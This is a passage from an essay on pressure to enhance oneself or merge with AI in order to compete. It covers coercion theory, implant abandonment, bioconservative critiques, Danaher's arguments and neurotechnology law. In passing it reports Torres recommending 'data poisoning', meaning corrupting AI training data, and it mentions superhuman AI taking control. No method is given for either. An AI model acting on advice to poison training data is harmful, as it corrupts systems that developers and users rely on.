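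Whether Ines's case meets Wertheimer's other requirement depends on what other insurers do. If another insurer would hire her to settle 42 claims a day, she can reasonably refuse the implant and leave. If every insurer has raised its target, she is entitled to give in. But then no single firm has created her situation, so it is harder to say who coerced her.

Philosophers disagree about whether such cases involve coercion. In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) reports that Nozick denied that capitalists coerce a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation, because they act within their rights. Zimmerman thought an offer could coerce if the person making it also kept the worker from something better. That would apply if the firm had made Ines sign a contract that barred her from working for its rivals. Joel Feinberg went further and held that an offer can coerce whenever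 it leaves someone no acceptable alternative, even if the person making it didn't cause her predicament. On his view, Ines may be coerced even if nobody in her industry intended it.

Feinberg's view describes Ines's position well, but it makes it hard to explain why her consent to the operation would ever be valid, since many people take jobs and undergo treatments because the alternatives are dreadful. It seems better to say that competition alone doesn't coerce Ines, though it may still be unfair to her. Something can be wrong with an arrangement that leaves people only bad choices, even if no one has threatened them.

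### The comparison with literacy

Supporters of enhancement can reply that the spread of literacy also penalised people who refused to learn. Someone who won't learn to read can't do most jobs, and society has rebuilt nearly everything around people who can read. Few people think this wrongs those who refuse. The comparison suits Ball's case for merging, because he likens AI to writing.

The reply does show that a practice isn't wrong merely because it leaves those who refuse worse off. But literacy spread partly because governments ordered children to attend school and paid for it, so hardly anyone had to choose between a skill they couldn't afford and a worse life. Reading also needs no surgery, and people who have learned to read can still do it if the school closes. Most of its benefits don't depend on other people being unable to read, since a letter from a friend is worth just as much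 when everyone is literate.

There would be a strong case for treating an enhancement with those features the same way. A cheap, safe and lasting improvement in memory might qualify, but an implant that needs an operation, a battery and a company's software would not. A society that accepted the penalty for illiteracy could therefore consistently object to the penalty on Ines.

### What people expect

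The best evidence on whether people expect such pressure is from Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, which reports a November 2021 survey of 10,260 American adults. Pew asked about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information more quickly and accurately. If the chips became widespread, 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one, and 38% thought they wouldn't. Only 20% said they would want a chip themselves, while 78% said they wouldn't. At least 38% of respondents therefore didn't want a chip but expected most people to feel pressure to get one.

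The question was about "most people", so the answers don't show how many respondents thought they would feel the pressure themselves or give in to it. Respondents did see a reason for the pressure, since 62% expected the chips to make people more productive at work and 57% expected a wider gap between rich and poor.

Pressure would also fall more heavily on some groups. Among highly religious Americans, 81% thought the chips would cross a line that people shouldn't cross, compared with half of the least religious. If employers preferred workers with implants, they would in effect favor less religious workers, even if they didn't intend to.

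In a 2016 Pew survey of more than 4,000 Americans, 32% wanted a chip for "much-improved cognitive abilities" and 66% didn't, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Interest was lower in 2021, though Pew had changed the wording a little. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a YouGov survey across 17 countries and territories in which 20% would consider a brain chip if one came to market, which is a weaker commitment than wanting one.

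Pew collected these figures in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and asked about faster and more accurate thinking, not about keeping up with machines. Someone who saw no need for a chip then might see one after watching AI take over much of her work, or she might be more wary. Polling has not established which reaction is more common.

### A supporter's worry about opting out

Dean Ball supports merging with AI, but his greatest worry about it is that nobody may be able to refuse. In his Hyperdimensional essay, he hopes that people can opt out wholly or in part for medical, family, religious or other personal reasons. He doubts that markets will allow this, arguing that they are evolutionary processes and that those who merge will probably outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He concludes that governments will eventually have to protect those who decline.

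Ball is otherwise deeply sceptical of regulating the merge, particularly early on, and treats the choice to merge as each person's own. He makes the exception on liberal grounds, because a right to choose is worth little if one option leaves a person unable to earn a living. He doesn't say what the protection should consist of.

His prediction holds only if merging makes people much more capable, which no present device does for a healthy person. So the better merging works, as he hopes it will, the greater the danger he describes. The earphones and headsets he mostly has in mind would at least be easy to give up, since a user could take them off and be no worse off than before, apart from the work she lost.

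### Getting out again

An implant is much harder to give up than a go pill, which wears off in about four hours. According to Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues in *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, Neuralink's leadership has suggested that surgeons might be able to remove its electrode threads in the first three months. After that, scar tissue forms and the threads become embedded in the brain. Even replacing an obsolete spinal stimulator costs an estimated $40,000.

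People with implants can also lose them when they want to keep them. Kouvas and colleagues call this "neuroabandonment" and list companies that stopped supporting devices people were using:

| Company | What the implant did | People with it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroControl | Restored grasp to paralysed hands | More than 250 | Closed in 2001; technical support ended |
| NeuroVista | Predicted epileptic seizures | 15 | Went bankrupt in 2013; users received advice to have it removed |
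| Autonomic Technologies | Eased cluster headaches | More than 700 | Collapsed in 2019; users lost the software that adjusts it |
| Nuvectra | Relieved chronic pain | More than 3,000 | Went bankrupt in 2019; the buyer stopped marketing it |
| Second Sight | Gave blind people some vision | About 350 | Laid off most staff in 2020; support ended |

Several of these devices worked. NeuroVista's device met its criteria in 11 of 15 patients. One of the patients was Rita Leggett, the Australian woman who felt that surgeons had taken away part of her. Saver and Saver report that her husband offered to buy the implant, but the company refused, partly because the implant contained proprietary parts. Accounts differ on how far anyone forced her to give it up, but without a company to monitor the device or replace its batteries, she had little choice. Ines is in much the same position in an industry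 where every target has risen.

Users of the headache implant fared differently depending on their skills. Russo, in *Help in a technological no-man's land*, describes Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer who has kept his own device working with great effort. Another company later acquired the technology and, according to Saver and Saver, restored access to the software, but Russo reports that most users' devices had stopped working long before.

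A trial can also end because the average patient didn't benefit. In the BROADEN trial, surgeons implanted electrodes to treat severe depression, and after six months patients with active devices had not improved significantly more than a control group. Forty-four patients who thought they had benefited asked to keep their implants. The company had promised to pay for either removal or a rechargeable battery, but not for maintenance or further operations, which some patients couldn't afford.

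One implant developer, interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, called this a grey area because participants hear many times that a trial may not benefit them and agree anyway. Their agreement may be less informed than that suggests. A few days to a few weeks after consenting, about a third of participants in one study that Saver and Saver cite couldn't recall any discussion of what would happen after the trial. *Consent in flux* raises the further difficulty that a person agrees to lose a device before she knows what it is like to have it as part of her.

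Fewer than 200 people have permanent brain-computer interfaces for movement, so few people are at risk now. Many more would be if healthy workers took implants to keep their jobs. An assessor who had the operation and later regretted it would still face a target of 55 claims a day, perhaps after years without practice at working unaided. In Pew's survey, 59% of Americans said brain chips would be more acceptable if people could switch the effects on and off. Ines's colleagues could have such a switch and still be unable to turn the effects off without risking their jobs.

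## Conservative arguments against and for enhancement

Many people who refuse an implant would do so even if it were safe and free, because they think people shouldn't remake themselves. Bioconservatives have tried to justify this view. Their best-known arguments date from the early 2000s, when the enhancements in the news were steroids, memory pills and designer children, which people would have used to compete with one another. Some of those arguments hold up much better than others when applied to competition with machines.

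### Gifts and mastery

The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) rejects most of the usual objections to enhancement before he makes his own in *The Case Against Perfection*. He says that enhancement adds no new kind of unfairness to sport, because some athletes have always had better genes than others. He also denies that genetic design takes away a child's freedom to choose her traits, since no child ever had that freedom. He grants that parents who buy growth hormone could start a wasteful race over height, but he thinks this objection doesn't address why they want taller children so badly.

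Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He argues that people's talents are partly unearned gifts, and that enhancement expresses a "drive to mastery" that would leave nothing to chance. Parents can't choose what their children are like, which he thinks teaches them what the theologian William May called "openness to the unbidden". Sandel accepts medicine because healing a child lets her natural abilities flourish.

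Sandel expects the loss of this attitude to have practical effects. A coach can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and might one day blame him for being too short. Healthy people help pay for the sick through insurance partly because nobody knows who will fall ill, so people with proof of good genes would leave the pool. Similarly, he thinks successful people have the most reason to share their earnings when they see their talent as luck.

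Sandel's phrase "drive to mastery" hardly describes Ines, the claims assessor who would take an implant only to keep her job. He partly anticipated her case when he called steroids and stimulants "a bid for compliance" with a competitive society's demands. Her problem is the demand, and advising her to appreciate her gifts wouldn't lower her target. "Drive to mastery" fits the companies trying to build superhuman AI better than the people trying to keep up with it, so a reader who agrees with Sandel has at least as much reason to object to the AI as to the implant.

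His prediction about blame fits Ines's office well. Once an implant is on sale, her manager can treat her speed as something she chose. His prediction about sharing is less certain. If AI can take over lawyers' work as easily as clerks' work, nobody knows who will lose their livelihood next, so people have the same reason to pool their risks as those who buy health insurance, though that might last only until it became clear who owned the machines.

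Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a post about the book Sandel based on his essay, points out that he doesn't explicitly call for a ban. He criticizes people's motives, so Clara and Ruth, the two accountants, could both fully agree with him and still be caught in their race.

### Children designed by someone else

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried about the relationship between genetically designed people and their designers. A girl can argue with her parents about how they raised her, and reject much of it as a teenager, but she can't argue with a genetic programme. Habermas feared that a designed child would find it hard to see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of the people who had planned it. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because a child can be presumed to agree to that.

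Sandel's point that nobody chooses her own genes counts against this, though not conclusively. When parents choose a child's genes, their plans for her shape the choice, which isn't true of genes she gets by chance. This difference matters most when parents design a child for a purpose. Parents who select an embryo so that their child can compete with AI have a purpose in mind for her, and AI may make it obsolete while she is still very young. The children in Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would face a heavier expectation, since people would have engineered them to solve a particular research problem. Today's embryo selection is a much weaker form of design, and a child who gained seven IQ points from it couldn't tell which of her thoughts resulted from it.

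Habermas was writing about people whose genes were altered without their consent, so his argument doesn't apply directly to an adult who asks for an operation. It applies better to what happens afterwards, because a woman who merged with a company's AI would have agreed to the first version but would have little more say over each update than a child has over her genes.

### Equal rights and human nature

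The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thought that transhumanism threatened equality first. In *Transhumanism*, a short article for a magazine feature on the world's most dangerous ideas, Fukuyama (2004) traces equal rights to the belief that all people share a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence. It took long political struggles for everyone to be recognised as sharing that essence. He asks what rights people who turned themselves into something superior would claim over those left behind. He also anticipated an enhancement race, asking, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?"

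If the shared essence matters far more than differences in intelligence, a modest rise in intelligence can't damage it. Fukuyama's argument therefore works only against enhancements so large that they change what a person is, which puts him closer to Agar than his rhetoric suggests. The same premise should also comfort people who are outperformed by machines. A person surpassed by AI at every skill has the same right to vote as before, because that right never depended on skill.

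Fukuyama's remedy is weaker than his premise, because refusing enhancement keeps people equal to one another but doesn't stop companies from building something superior to them. An AI, or more likely its owners, could still end up with far more power than ordinary citizens. Citizens no longer needed as workers or soldiers would also have less bargaining power to defend their rights. Enhancement would restore that bargaining power only if it kept them useful, and no existing enhancement does.

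Francis Fukuyama argues that human traits come as a package, so changing one would change others in ways we can't foresee. He says people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and people without aggression couldn't defend themselves. This is a good reason to go slowly with drugs or genes that alter temperament. It is also a reason to be nervous about merging with AI, since nobody knows what a constant supply of ready-made answers would do to curiosity or patience.

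### Doing a thing oneself

Leon Kass trained as a physician and biochemist before he turned to philosophy. *Life, Liberty, and the Defense of Human Dignity*, a First Things review of one of his books, describes him as a defender of the dignity of our given human nature. In a lecture published in The New Atlantis as *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, he began with a toast to biomedical science, then warned against its promise of a "better-than-human future". Kass believes the pursuit of perfection of body and mind is the deepest source of public anxiety about biotechnology, and perhaps the most neglected.

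Part of his case is that someone who practises the violin can see why she is getting better, because she does the practising. A drug works whether or not she understands it, and she only feels the result.

Kass's concern for human activity separates whatever helps a person act from whatever acts in her place, whether it is biological or a tool. A student who has a chatbot write her essay is even less involved than one who takes a pill and writes it herself, although the pill counts as enhancement and the chatbot doesn't. This standard could easily permit a treatment for poor memory and rule out an AI implant.

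### The Vatican on AI and transhumanism

The Catholic Church has produced the fullest recent version of these arguments. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, starts by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence". AI researchers use the word functionally, so a system counts as intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it produces them. In the Church's view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It grows through having a body, a history and relationships with others, and it includes moral judgment and an openness to truth for its own sake.

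Anyone who accepts this distinction has much less reason to want to keep pace with machines, because being outperformed at tasks doesn't make her less of a person. She might still lose her wages, though.

The note's argument is weaker where it relies on what AI can't do. It describes most AI systems as "narrow" ones that handle a single function, and says that AI can perform tasks but can't think. That description was already becoming outdated in January 2025, and AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics. Catholics who base their case on AI's limits will have to revise it with each new model. They could instead rely on the claim that a person's worth doesn't depend on her performance, which no amount of progress in AI would undermine.

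The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, which the Vatican published in March 2026, is about transhumanism and related ideas. The commission calls the quest for technological immortality naive and arrogant, but it doesn't condemn every enhancement. It asks how far people can improve their performance while keeping the human good as the goal, but gives no threshold. It considers resentment of the human condition a poor place to start, and suggests that those who want to improve humanity should first make sure that families can afford to raise children.

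Its most concrete argument is about institutions. The commission fears a split between a superior, equipped humanity and a primitive one "ultimately doomed for extinction". It observes that hospitals and schools exist because people have common needs, and that transhumanists struggle to say what would become of these institutions. People who learned everything through an interface might not see why they should pay for schools. This is Sandel's point about insurance on a larger scale, and it is stronger than most of the theology for readers who don't share the faith.

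The commission mainly answers people like Kurzweil, who want to be more than human. It has less to offer people who would be content as they are if they felt no pressure from machines. It also describes artificial general intelligence as a distant goal, and people who want to merge with machines out of fear would reject that premise before considering its other arguments.

Pope Leo XIV discusses AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a letter that sets out papal teaching). PBS NewsHour's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto that ponders* (2026) reported on its release on 25 May that he wanted developers to work for the common good rather than profit. Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) notes that he also criticises transhumanism, and quotes him saying that a slower pace in adopting AI "does not mean opposing progress".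 He adds that a more moral AI isn't enough if a few people decide its morality. This concern applies even more strongly to an AI inside someone's head.

*“Superintelligence” as Caricature* (2026), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's November meeting, makes another religious argument against enhancement. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The paper identifies this with what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. It argues that cleverness can't properly be attributed to God, so people who enhance it make themselves into caricatures of God, with a few features exaggerated at the expense of the rest.

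A secular reader could take this as a warning against improving one ability while neglecting judgment, as with tsvibt's three-year-old who has an adult's strength. But a citizen trying to follow a budget or a supervisor trying to catch an AI's mistakes needs cleverness as well as judgment, and a little more cleverness wouldn't make either of them a caricature.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that transhumanism was incompatible with American ideals, and he wanted some work, such as driving, kept for people. Many of the AI industry's closest allies are also Republicans, so his view is far from a consensus among conservatives in Washington.

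### Whether a successful merge would be an extinction

Some of the harshest criticism of merging with AI now comes from the left. Altman's essay presents the merge as humanity's best hope of surviving superhuman AI. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* responds that people who became digital minds would belong to a different species, so Altman's plan for avoiding human extinction would bring it about. The article calls him a "pro-extinctionist", which it defines as someone who thinks posthumans should replace humanity.

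The philosopher Émile Torres makes the same charge at greater length in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). Torres describes uploaded minds as software that never ages and can swap memories, until the boundaries between individuals dissolve. Torres also doubts that billionaires would let everyone else join them.

Altman has said and done things that his critics can cite. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge would upload people's brains into the cloud, and that he would love that. He later signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitized after his death. This May, however, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not to replace them.

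The charge that merging with AI would end humanity is much weaker against forms of merging other than uploading. Implants aren't inherited, so if two people with AI in their heads have a baby, the baby is an ordinary member of *Homo sapiens*. Merging by implant could end humanity only if people stopped having children or gave up their bodies. Genetic engineering would be more likely to end it, because parents would pass on the changes, though this would take many generations.

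Whether uploading kills people depends on the unsettled dispute over personal identity. If an upload is only a copy, anyone who gives up their body to become one dies, and humanity would go extinct if everybody did so. If the person survives, nobody has been killed, and "extinction" means instead that humanity has turned into something else. Many people would still count that as a terrible loss, of the kind Agar describes, but Kurzweil would call it growth.

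The Truthdig article also overstates what Altman said. According to the article, he predicted that AI will enslave everyone who doesn't merge with it. In the interview, he said that without a merge there would be conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", leaving open which side would win.

Even so, the critics have found a gap in the case for merging. Advocates who say merging would save humanity need to explain what would remain of humanity afterward, and this is harder to explain the more completely they expect people to merge.

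Torres doesn't oppose all changes to the body. They accept pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes for Parkinson's disease, and object only to technology that would replace the human condition instead of improving it. They also think a milder merge with AI is under way. When Torres asked a class of 350 at Case Western Reserve University to raise a hand if they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to produce a whole assignment, two-thirds did. This is weak evidence of how many students cheat, since many could have been thinking of the same classmate. But Torres is reasonable to worry that if students leave their thinking to AI, losing access to it would be like a serious but reversible form of brain damage.

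### Limiting AI and leaving people as they are

These critics disagree about God and capitalism, but most of the recent ones broadly want to restrain AI so that people needn't change. The Pope asks for regulation and patience. Torres recommends boycotts, protests, pressure on politicians and "data poisoning", which means slipping corrupted material into the data companies use to train AI.

Restraining AI first requires somebody able to do it, and Altman and Ball both doubt that anyone can. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments could, but they want the halt to last only until enhanced researchers or some other solution make it unnecessary. A society that ruled out enhancement would need another way to end the halt, or would have to maintain it for as long as anyone knew how to build advanced AI.

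Limits on AI would also have to fit the danger they are meant to prevent. Stopping companies from training more powerful systems might prevent a superhuman AI from taking control, but it wouldn't protect a translator whose work today's software can already do. To protect her, a government would have to restrict how firms use the AI they already have, and deal with foreign firms that used it freely and charged less. Critics of merging with AI often discuss both dangers together, though preventing a takeover would require control over a few very large developers, and protecting jobs would require control over nearly every employer.

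Slowing the AI industry might also delay cures, and the people harmed would include patients who have no view on transhumanism. Leo's request for a slower pace in some cases is easier to justify than a permanent stop, because it lets governments weigh the benefits of each use.

A partial version looks the most practical. A country could keep people in charge of its courts and classrooms while letting AI search for drugs. It could do this even if other countries didn't, since a verdict doesn't lose its value because judges abroad reach theirs faster. Export industries, however, are exposed to faster competitors abroad.

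Holding AI back would also not stop people from competing with each other. Clara and Ruth competed for their promotion before any machine arrived, and would do so again.

### Danaher's conservative case for enhancement

In 2016 Danaher argued that people who want to keep their way of life should support enhancement. He borrowed his starting point from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Suppose someone offers to replace your dog with another that you are guaranteed to love even more. Many people would refuse, because they value the dog they have and their history with him. Cohen thought it reasonable to keep existing things of value even when something better was on offer, and he took this to be a reason against enhancement.

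Danaher added a caution familiar from Edmund Burke, that existing arrangements may contain wisdom nobody can fully spell out, so replacing them is risky. He left out any claim that human nature is fixed or sacred. His argument then runs:

1. People ought to keep their present set of values, even if some future set might be better.
2. Giving priority to biomedical enhancement can help them do so, because other technologies threaten those values.
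3. So people ought to give priority to biomedical enhancement.

He assumes the first premise and defends the second. The threat comes from technology outside the body, and he finds it in three parts of life.

Besides providing an income, work lets people master something, contribute to society, belong to a group and earn respect. A basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they worked, would replace some of the wages but none of these other benefits. Enhancement might let people "keep pace" with AI and stay in their jobs.

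Danaher was concerned with whether citizens can understand and take part in government decisions that affect them. One of his examples is a system at the Massachusetts motor vehicle registry that searched licence photographs for faces that looked too alike and, when it found a match, sent a letter cancelling the licence. Such systems may be accurate and cheap, but if nobody can understand them, citizens have to defer to them blindly. Philosophers have long objected to rule by an educated elite on similar grounds, and Danaher calls the automated version "algocracy". Cognitive enhancement might help people understand the systems, as long as they also had education about them and a legal right to challenge them.

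The third threat is to personal achievement. For a result to be someone's achievement, it must be connected in the right way to what they did and thought. Software that plans a person's route and a robot that cooks their dinner weaken that connection, and Danaher cites studies in which people who relied on software lost some of the skill it replaced. Torres's students would be a good example. Torres concludes that people should resist the software, whereas Danaher suggests drugs that would make them less inclined to rely on it.

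His case for the registry is the least persuasive. He imagines clerks with neural implants that let them spot suspicious faces as quickly as the software. But the driver's complaint is that a letter arrived with no explanation and no chance to object beforehand. A clerk without an implant would fix that by checking each match and answering the telephone.

### The surgeon and the robot

Danaher's main example is a surgeon who has spent her life acquiring precise skills and a deep knowledge of the body. Her hospital buys robots that are more precise, never tire and receive the latest medical knowledge automatically, so it no longer needs her. Patients may do better, but she loses the work that made her life meaningful. Danaher says the hospital could have invested in her instead, with drugs to steady her hands, keep her alert and help her absorb new research. Patients would then have had better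 surgery, and she would have kept her vocation.

This works only if the drugs make her as safe as the robots. If the robots are still safer, the hospital has to choose between her sense of purpose and its patients' lives, and few patients would agree to a worse operation for her sake. Today's stimulants wouldn't make her that safe, and the robots would keep improving.

The hospital could try something stronger, such as an implant that indicated where the surgeon should cut. She would keep her job title, but by Danaher's own account of achievement she would lose much of what he wanted to save, because the result would no longer depend on her judgment. Danaher counts such implants as biomedical enhancement, but he would have done better to exclude those that do the thinking, since a machine can take over someone's work even when it is implanted in her.

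### Objections and replies

Danaher answered six objections to his argument. One was that conservatives could resist automation as well as enhancement. He conceded that this would probably be ideal, since it would preserve more, but he doubted that it was feasible, because automation was already part of everyday life, laws encouraged it and capitalism rewarded it. He thought people would have to choose which changes to resist. He argued that enhancement would help in all three areas at once, because memory and concentration are useful everywhere, whereas the threats came from many separate technologies.

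He said that last claim held only "until we develop generalized machine intelligence". AI has since moved a long way in that direction. One general-purpose model can now draft a contract, assess a benefits application and plan a holiday. A limit on the strongest of these models would therefore help in all three areas, and only a handful of companies build them. Resistance has better prospects than it did in 2016, though software that people have already downloaded is still as hard to recall.

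Danaher also considered the objection that enhancement might destroy other things conservatives care about, including, as Sandel feared, our gratitude for what we are given. He found arguments of this kind unpersuasive in themselves, and suggested that people could choose enhancements that strengthened gratitude and empathy. Failing that, he said, a conservative has to weigh the loss of gratitude against the loss of work, understandable government and achievement.

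The weighing is fair. Sandel would find the suggestion about gratitude laughable, because someone who takes a drug to feel thankful for the unbidden is trying to master their gratitude too. But the suggestion isn't quite absurd, since people already keep diaries to make themselves more grateful, and the gratitude seems real enough.

Danaher answered three objections more briefly. The first was that if a skilled person ends up doing things automatically, it might not matter whether the automation is in her or in a machine. He replied that some tasks, such as understanding a political decision, need conscious thought. The second was that a tool can be part of the mind. He replied that doing a sum in the head is more of an achievement than doing it on a calculator. The third was Agar's point that putting technology into the body is riskier than leaving it outside. Danaher agreed, but thought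 that leaving it all outside also had risks.

The last objection was that automation was moving so much faster than enhancement that humans might be unable to keep up whatever they did. Danaher accepted that this might be true but said it strengthened his argument, because a greater danger gave conservatives more reason to support enhancement.

But the size of a danger says nothing about whether a remedy works. Let *L* be the value of what people stand to lose, *e* the chance that a given sum spent on enhancement would save it, and *r* the chance that the same sum spent on limiting AI would. The two ways of spending the money are worth

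*e* × *L* and *r* × *L*

If, to use invented numbers, *e* is 1% and *r* is 5%, limiting AI is five times as good a use of the money. Doubling *L* doubles the value of both options, so limiting AI is still five times as good. If enhancement will certainly arrive too late, *e* is zero, and enhancement isn't worth paying for however great the danger.

A greater danger can justify spending more in total, including on options that are unlikely to work, so Danaher's reply supports some research into enhancement as insurance. But his conclusion that enhancement should have priority requires *e* to be higher than *r*. He argued in his answer about resistance that *r* is low. The objection about timing is that *e* is low too, and he never showed which is lower.

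### From cyborgs to games

By 2019 Danaher had changed his mind about the value of jobs as well as the timing. In his book *Automation and Utopia* he argues that people should welcome the automation of work, because most paid work is bad for the people who do it and likely to get worse. So he no longer thought jobs should be protected as one protects Fido. He still worried that automation in the rest of life could leave people passive, distracted and unable to understand the systems around them.

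The book considers two ways to flourish in such a world. One is a "cyborg utopia", in which people join themselves to technology and keep their central role. The chapter on cyborgs keeps much of the 2016 argument, since Danaher still thinks enhancement could preserve much that people value, and it might also open up new kinds of experience. But he doubts that this future is as attractive as it sounds. Enhanced people might have to compete again for the work they had escaped, and might depend on machines more than before. He also thinks the technology is a long way off.

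He prefers a "virtual utopia", where people stop trying to be the most useful beings around and devote themselves to games and other pursuits whose point is doing them well. People still play chess even though they cannot beat the best programs, which shows that this can work. He argued similarly in his reply to Sparrow the same year.

This position is more consistent than the earlier one because it no longer depends on people winning. It also gives up the first premise of the 2016 argument. A world organised around games is the kind of promised improvement that Cohen thought people could reasonably turn down, and a surgeon who loved her work might feel she had been offered Rex.

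Government is harder to replace with a game. Even a player with a fulfilling life would still be subject to automated decisions about tax, welfare and policing, and could lose her driving licence because of one. Danaher proposed in 2016 to help people concentrate and reason, teach them how the systems work, and give them the right to challenge the results. That still looks like a sensible response to this problem. Only helping people concentrate and reason calls for enhancement, and a modest kind might be enough.

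## Rules to limit a race and protect refusal

Lawmakers have written rules about implants mainly for patients who need a device and workers whose employers might force one on them. Ines, the claims assessor who doesn't want an implant but competes with colleagues who have one, belongs to neither group. Existing law deals fairly well with employers ordering workers to get an implant, less well with employers making one a condition of a job, and hardly at all with pressure from competing with colleagues who have one.

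### Approval of medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell an implant. Federal law defines a device broadly enough to include one that changes how a healthy body functions, so an implant for office workers would also need approval. But the FDA has no settled way of judging implants for healthy people. Its guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces, dated 20 May 2021 in its *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*, covers only patients with paralysis or amputation. Neuralink's new trial is for people with ALS, and Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that permission to run the trial isn't approval of the implant.

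The FDA assesses whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use. It could do the same for devices used by healthy people, as it already does for breast implants. But this assessment covers only the person who gets the device, so an implant that made its users 50% faster would count as very effective even if it put everyone else out of work.

If regulators approved an implant for ALS patients, a surgeon could also legally put it into a healthy person who asked for it. American doctors may generally use an approved device for other purposes, though its maker can't advertise those uses.

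### Neural data and neurorights

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment of October 2021 requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and information derived from it. It doesn't mention work or enhancement. Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, when it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi, through a headset he had bought.

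In April 2024, Colorado became the first American state to cover neural data in its privacy act. Companies need a person's consent to process the data, but the act doesn't protect people when they are acting as employees. California followed in September with SB 1223, which classes neural data as sensitive personal information, according to Perseus Strategies' *California Governor Gavin Newsom Signs the Nation’s Strongest Neurorights Bill into Law* (2024). Californians can tell a company to limit its use of such data, which is weaker protection than requiring consent first. Neither state appears to have brought a case over neural data yet. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission can only pursue unfair or deceptive practices case by case.

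California's latest law goes further by forbidding employers to use AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer employees' emotions, with no exception for employees who consent (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September with three other workplace bills (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The penalty is at most $500 per violation. Legislators dropped a clause that would have let employees sue, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The law exempts some aviation and defence work where federal rules or contracts make the surveillance necessary. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026), so nobody has enforced it yet.

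These laws protect people's brain data, but not their decision to accept or refuse an implant. AB 1883 could even get in the way of someone who needs one. Its definition of a surveillance tool covers almost any system that collects employees' data, so it might include a speech implant that an employer connected to its computers for a worker with ALS. A court would probably try to avoid that reading, but the text doesn't rule it out.

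### Bans on compulsory implants

Wisconsin passed the first American law against compulsory microchip implants in 2006, according to Fortune (2026). At least a dozen states now have such a law. Their legislators wrote the definitions with identity chips the size of a grain of rice in mind.

The California Legislature's *SB 362* (2007) covers the widest range of pressure. Nobody may "require, coerce, or compel" another person to have an identification device implanted. Coercion includes making a job, a promotion or any other benefit conditional on consent, and using any means that would make a reasonable person give in when she otherwise wouldn't. Violators face a penalty of up to $10,000, plus up to $1,000 for each day the violation continues. But the right to sue for damages belongs to a person "who is implanted", which doesn't include someone who refuses and loses a promotion.

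Washington's law does nearly the opposite, barring employers from even requesting that a worker or job applicant have a chip. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 11 March 2026, and it took effect on 11 June, according to LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Brianna Thomas, argued in Washington House Democrats' *Don’t chip me, bro!* (2026) that unequal power between employer and employee makes a free choice nearly impossible. Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2303* (2026) lets any employee harmed by a violation sue, including one who refused a chip, but it leaves "coerce" undefined and doesn't mention promotion.

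Nevada may go furthest, because workers there can't get chipped even voluntarily, according to the Tacoma Daily Index. Alabama makes violations a felony. These laws have hardly been tested. When Thomas introduced her bill, GeekWire reported that no employer was known to have sought to chip its staff.

### UNESCO's recommendation

The most direct statement on enhancement comes from UNESCO, whose member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in Samarkand in November 2025. It has applied since 12 November, according to Smedley (2025). A guide by three of UNESCO's national commissions sets out the main provisions. Neurotechnology at work should be strictly voluntary, workers should actively consent and be able to stop at any time, and employers should make decisions about it jointly with them. Healthy children shouldn't use it to improve their performance. Rules on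 enhancement shouldn't widen inequality or lead to discrimination.

The law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy, adds that states should prohibit "any direct or indirect pressure" to use enhancement. "Indirect" could mean an employer's hints or, more broadly, all pressure from competition. On the broad reading, a government could comply only by banning useful enhancements or by protecting people from competition with enhanced rivals. The recommendation isn't binding, so no court will have to decide which reading is right. It may still influence later laws, since UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

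### Bans on heritable gene editing

Many countries forbid changes to an embryo's DNA that descendants would inherit, even if the parents consent. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 allows people to alter the human genome only for medical purposes, and only if they don't aim to change the genome of any descendants. About thirty countries have ratified it, though not Germany or Britain, which has its own ban. Since 2015, the US Congress has repeatedly barred the FDA from considering trials of embryos with heritable changes.

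At least one scientist has been punished for doing what these bans prohibit, though under a more general law. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

The bans would stop germline engineering, the method with the largest theoretical gains. They don't cover embryo selection, because it changes no DNA. A separate British rule allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions, but some couples have sent their embryos' raw genetic data to an American company that ranks the embryos by predicted IQ.

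### An employer that never asks

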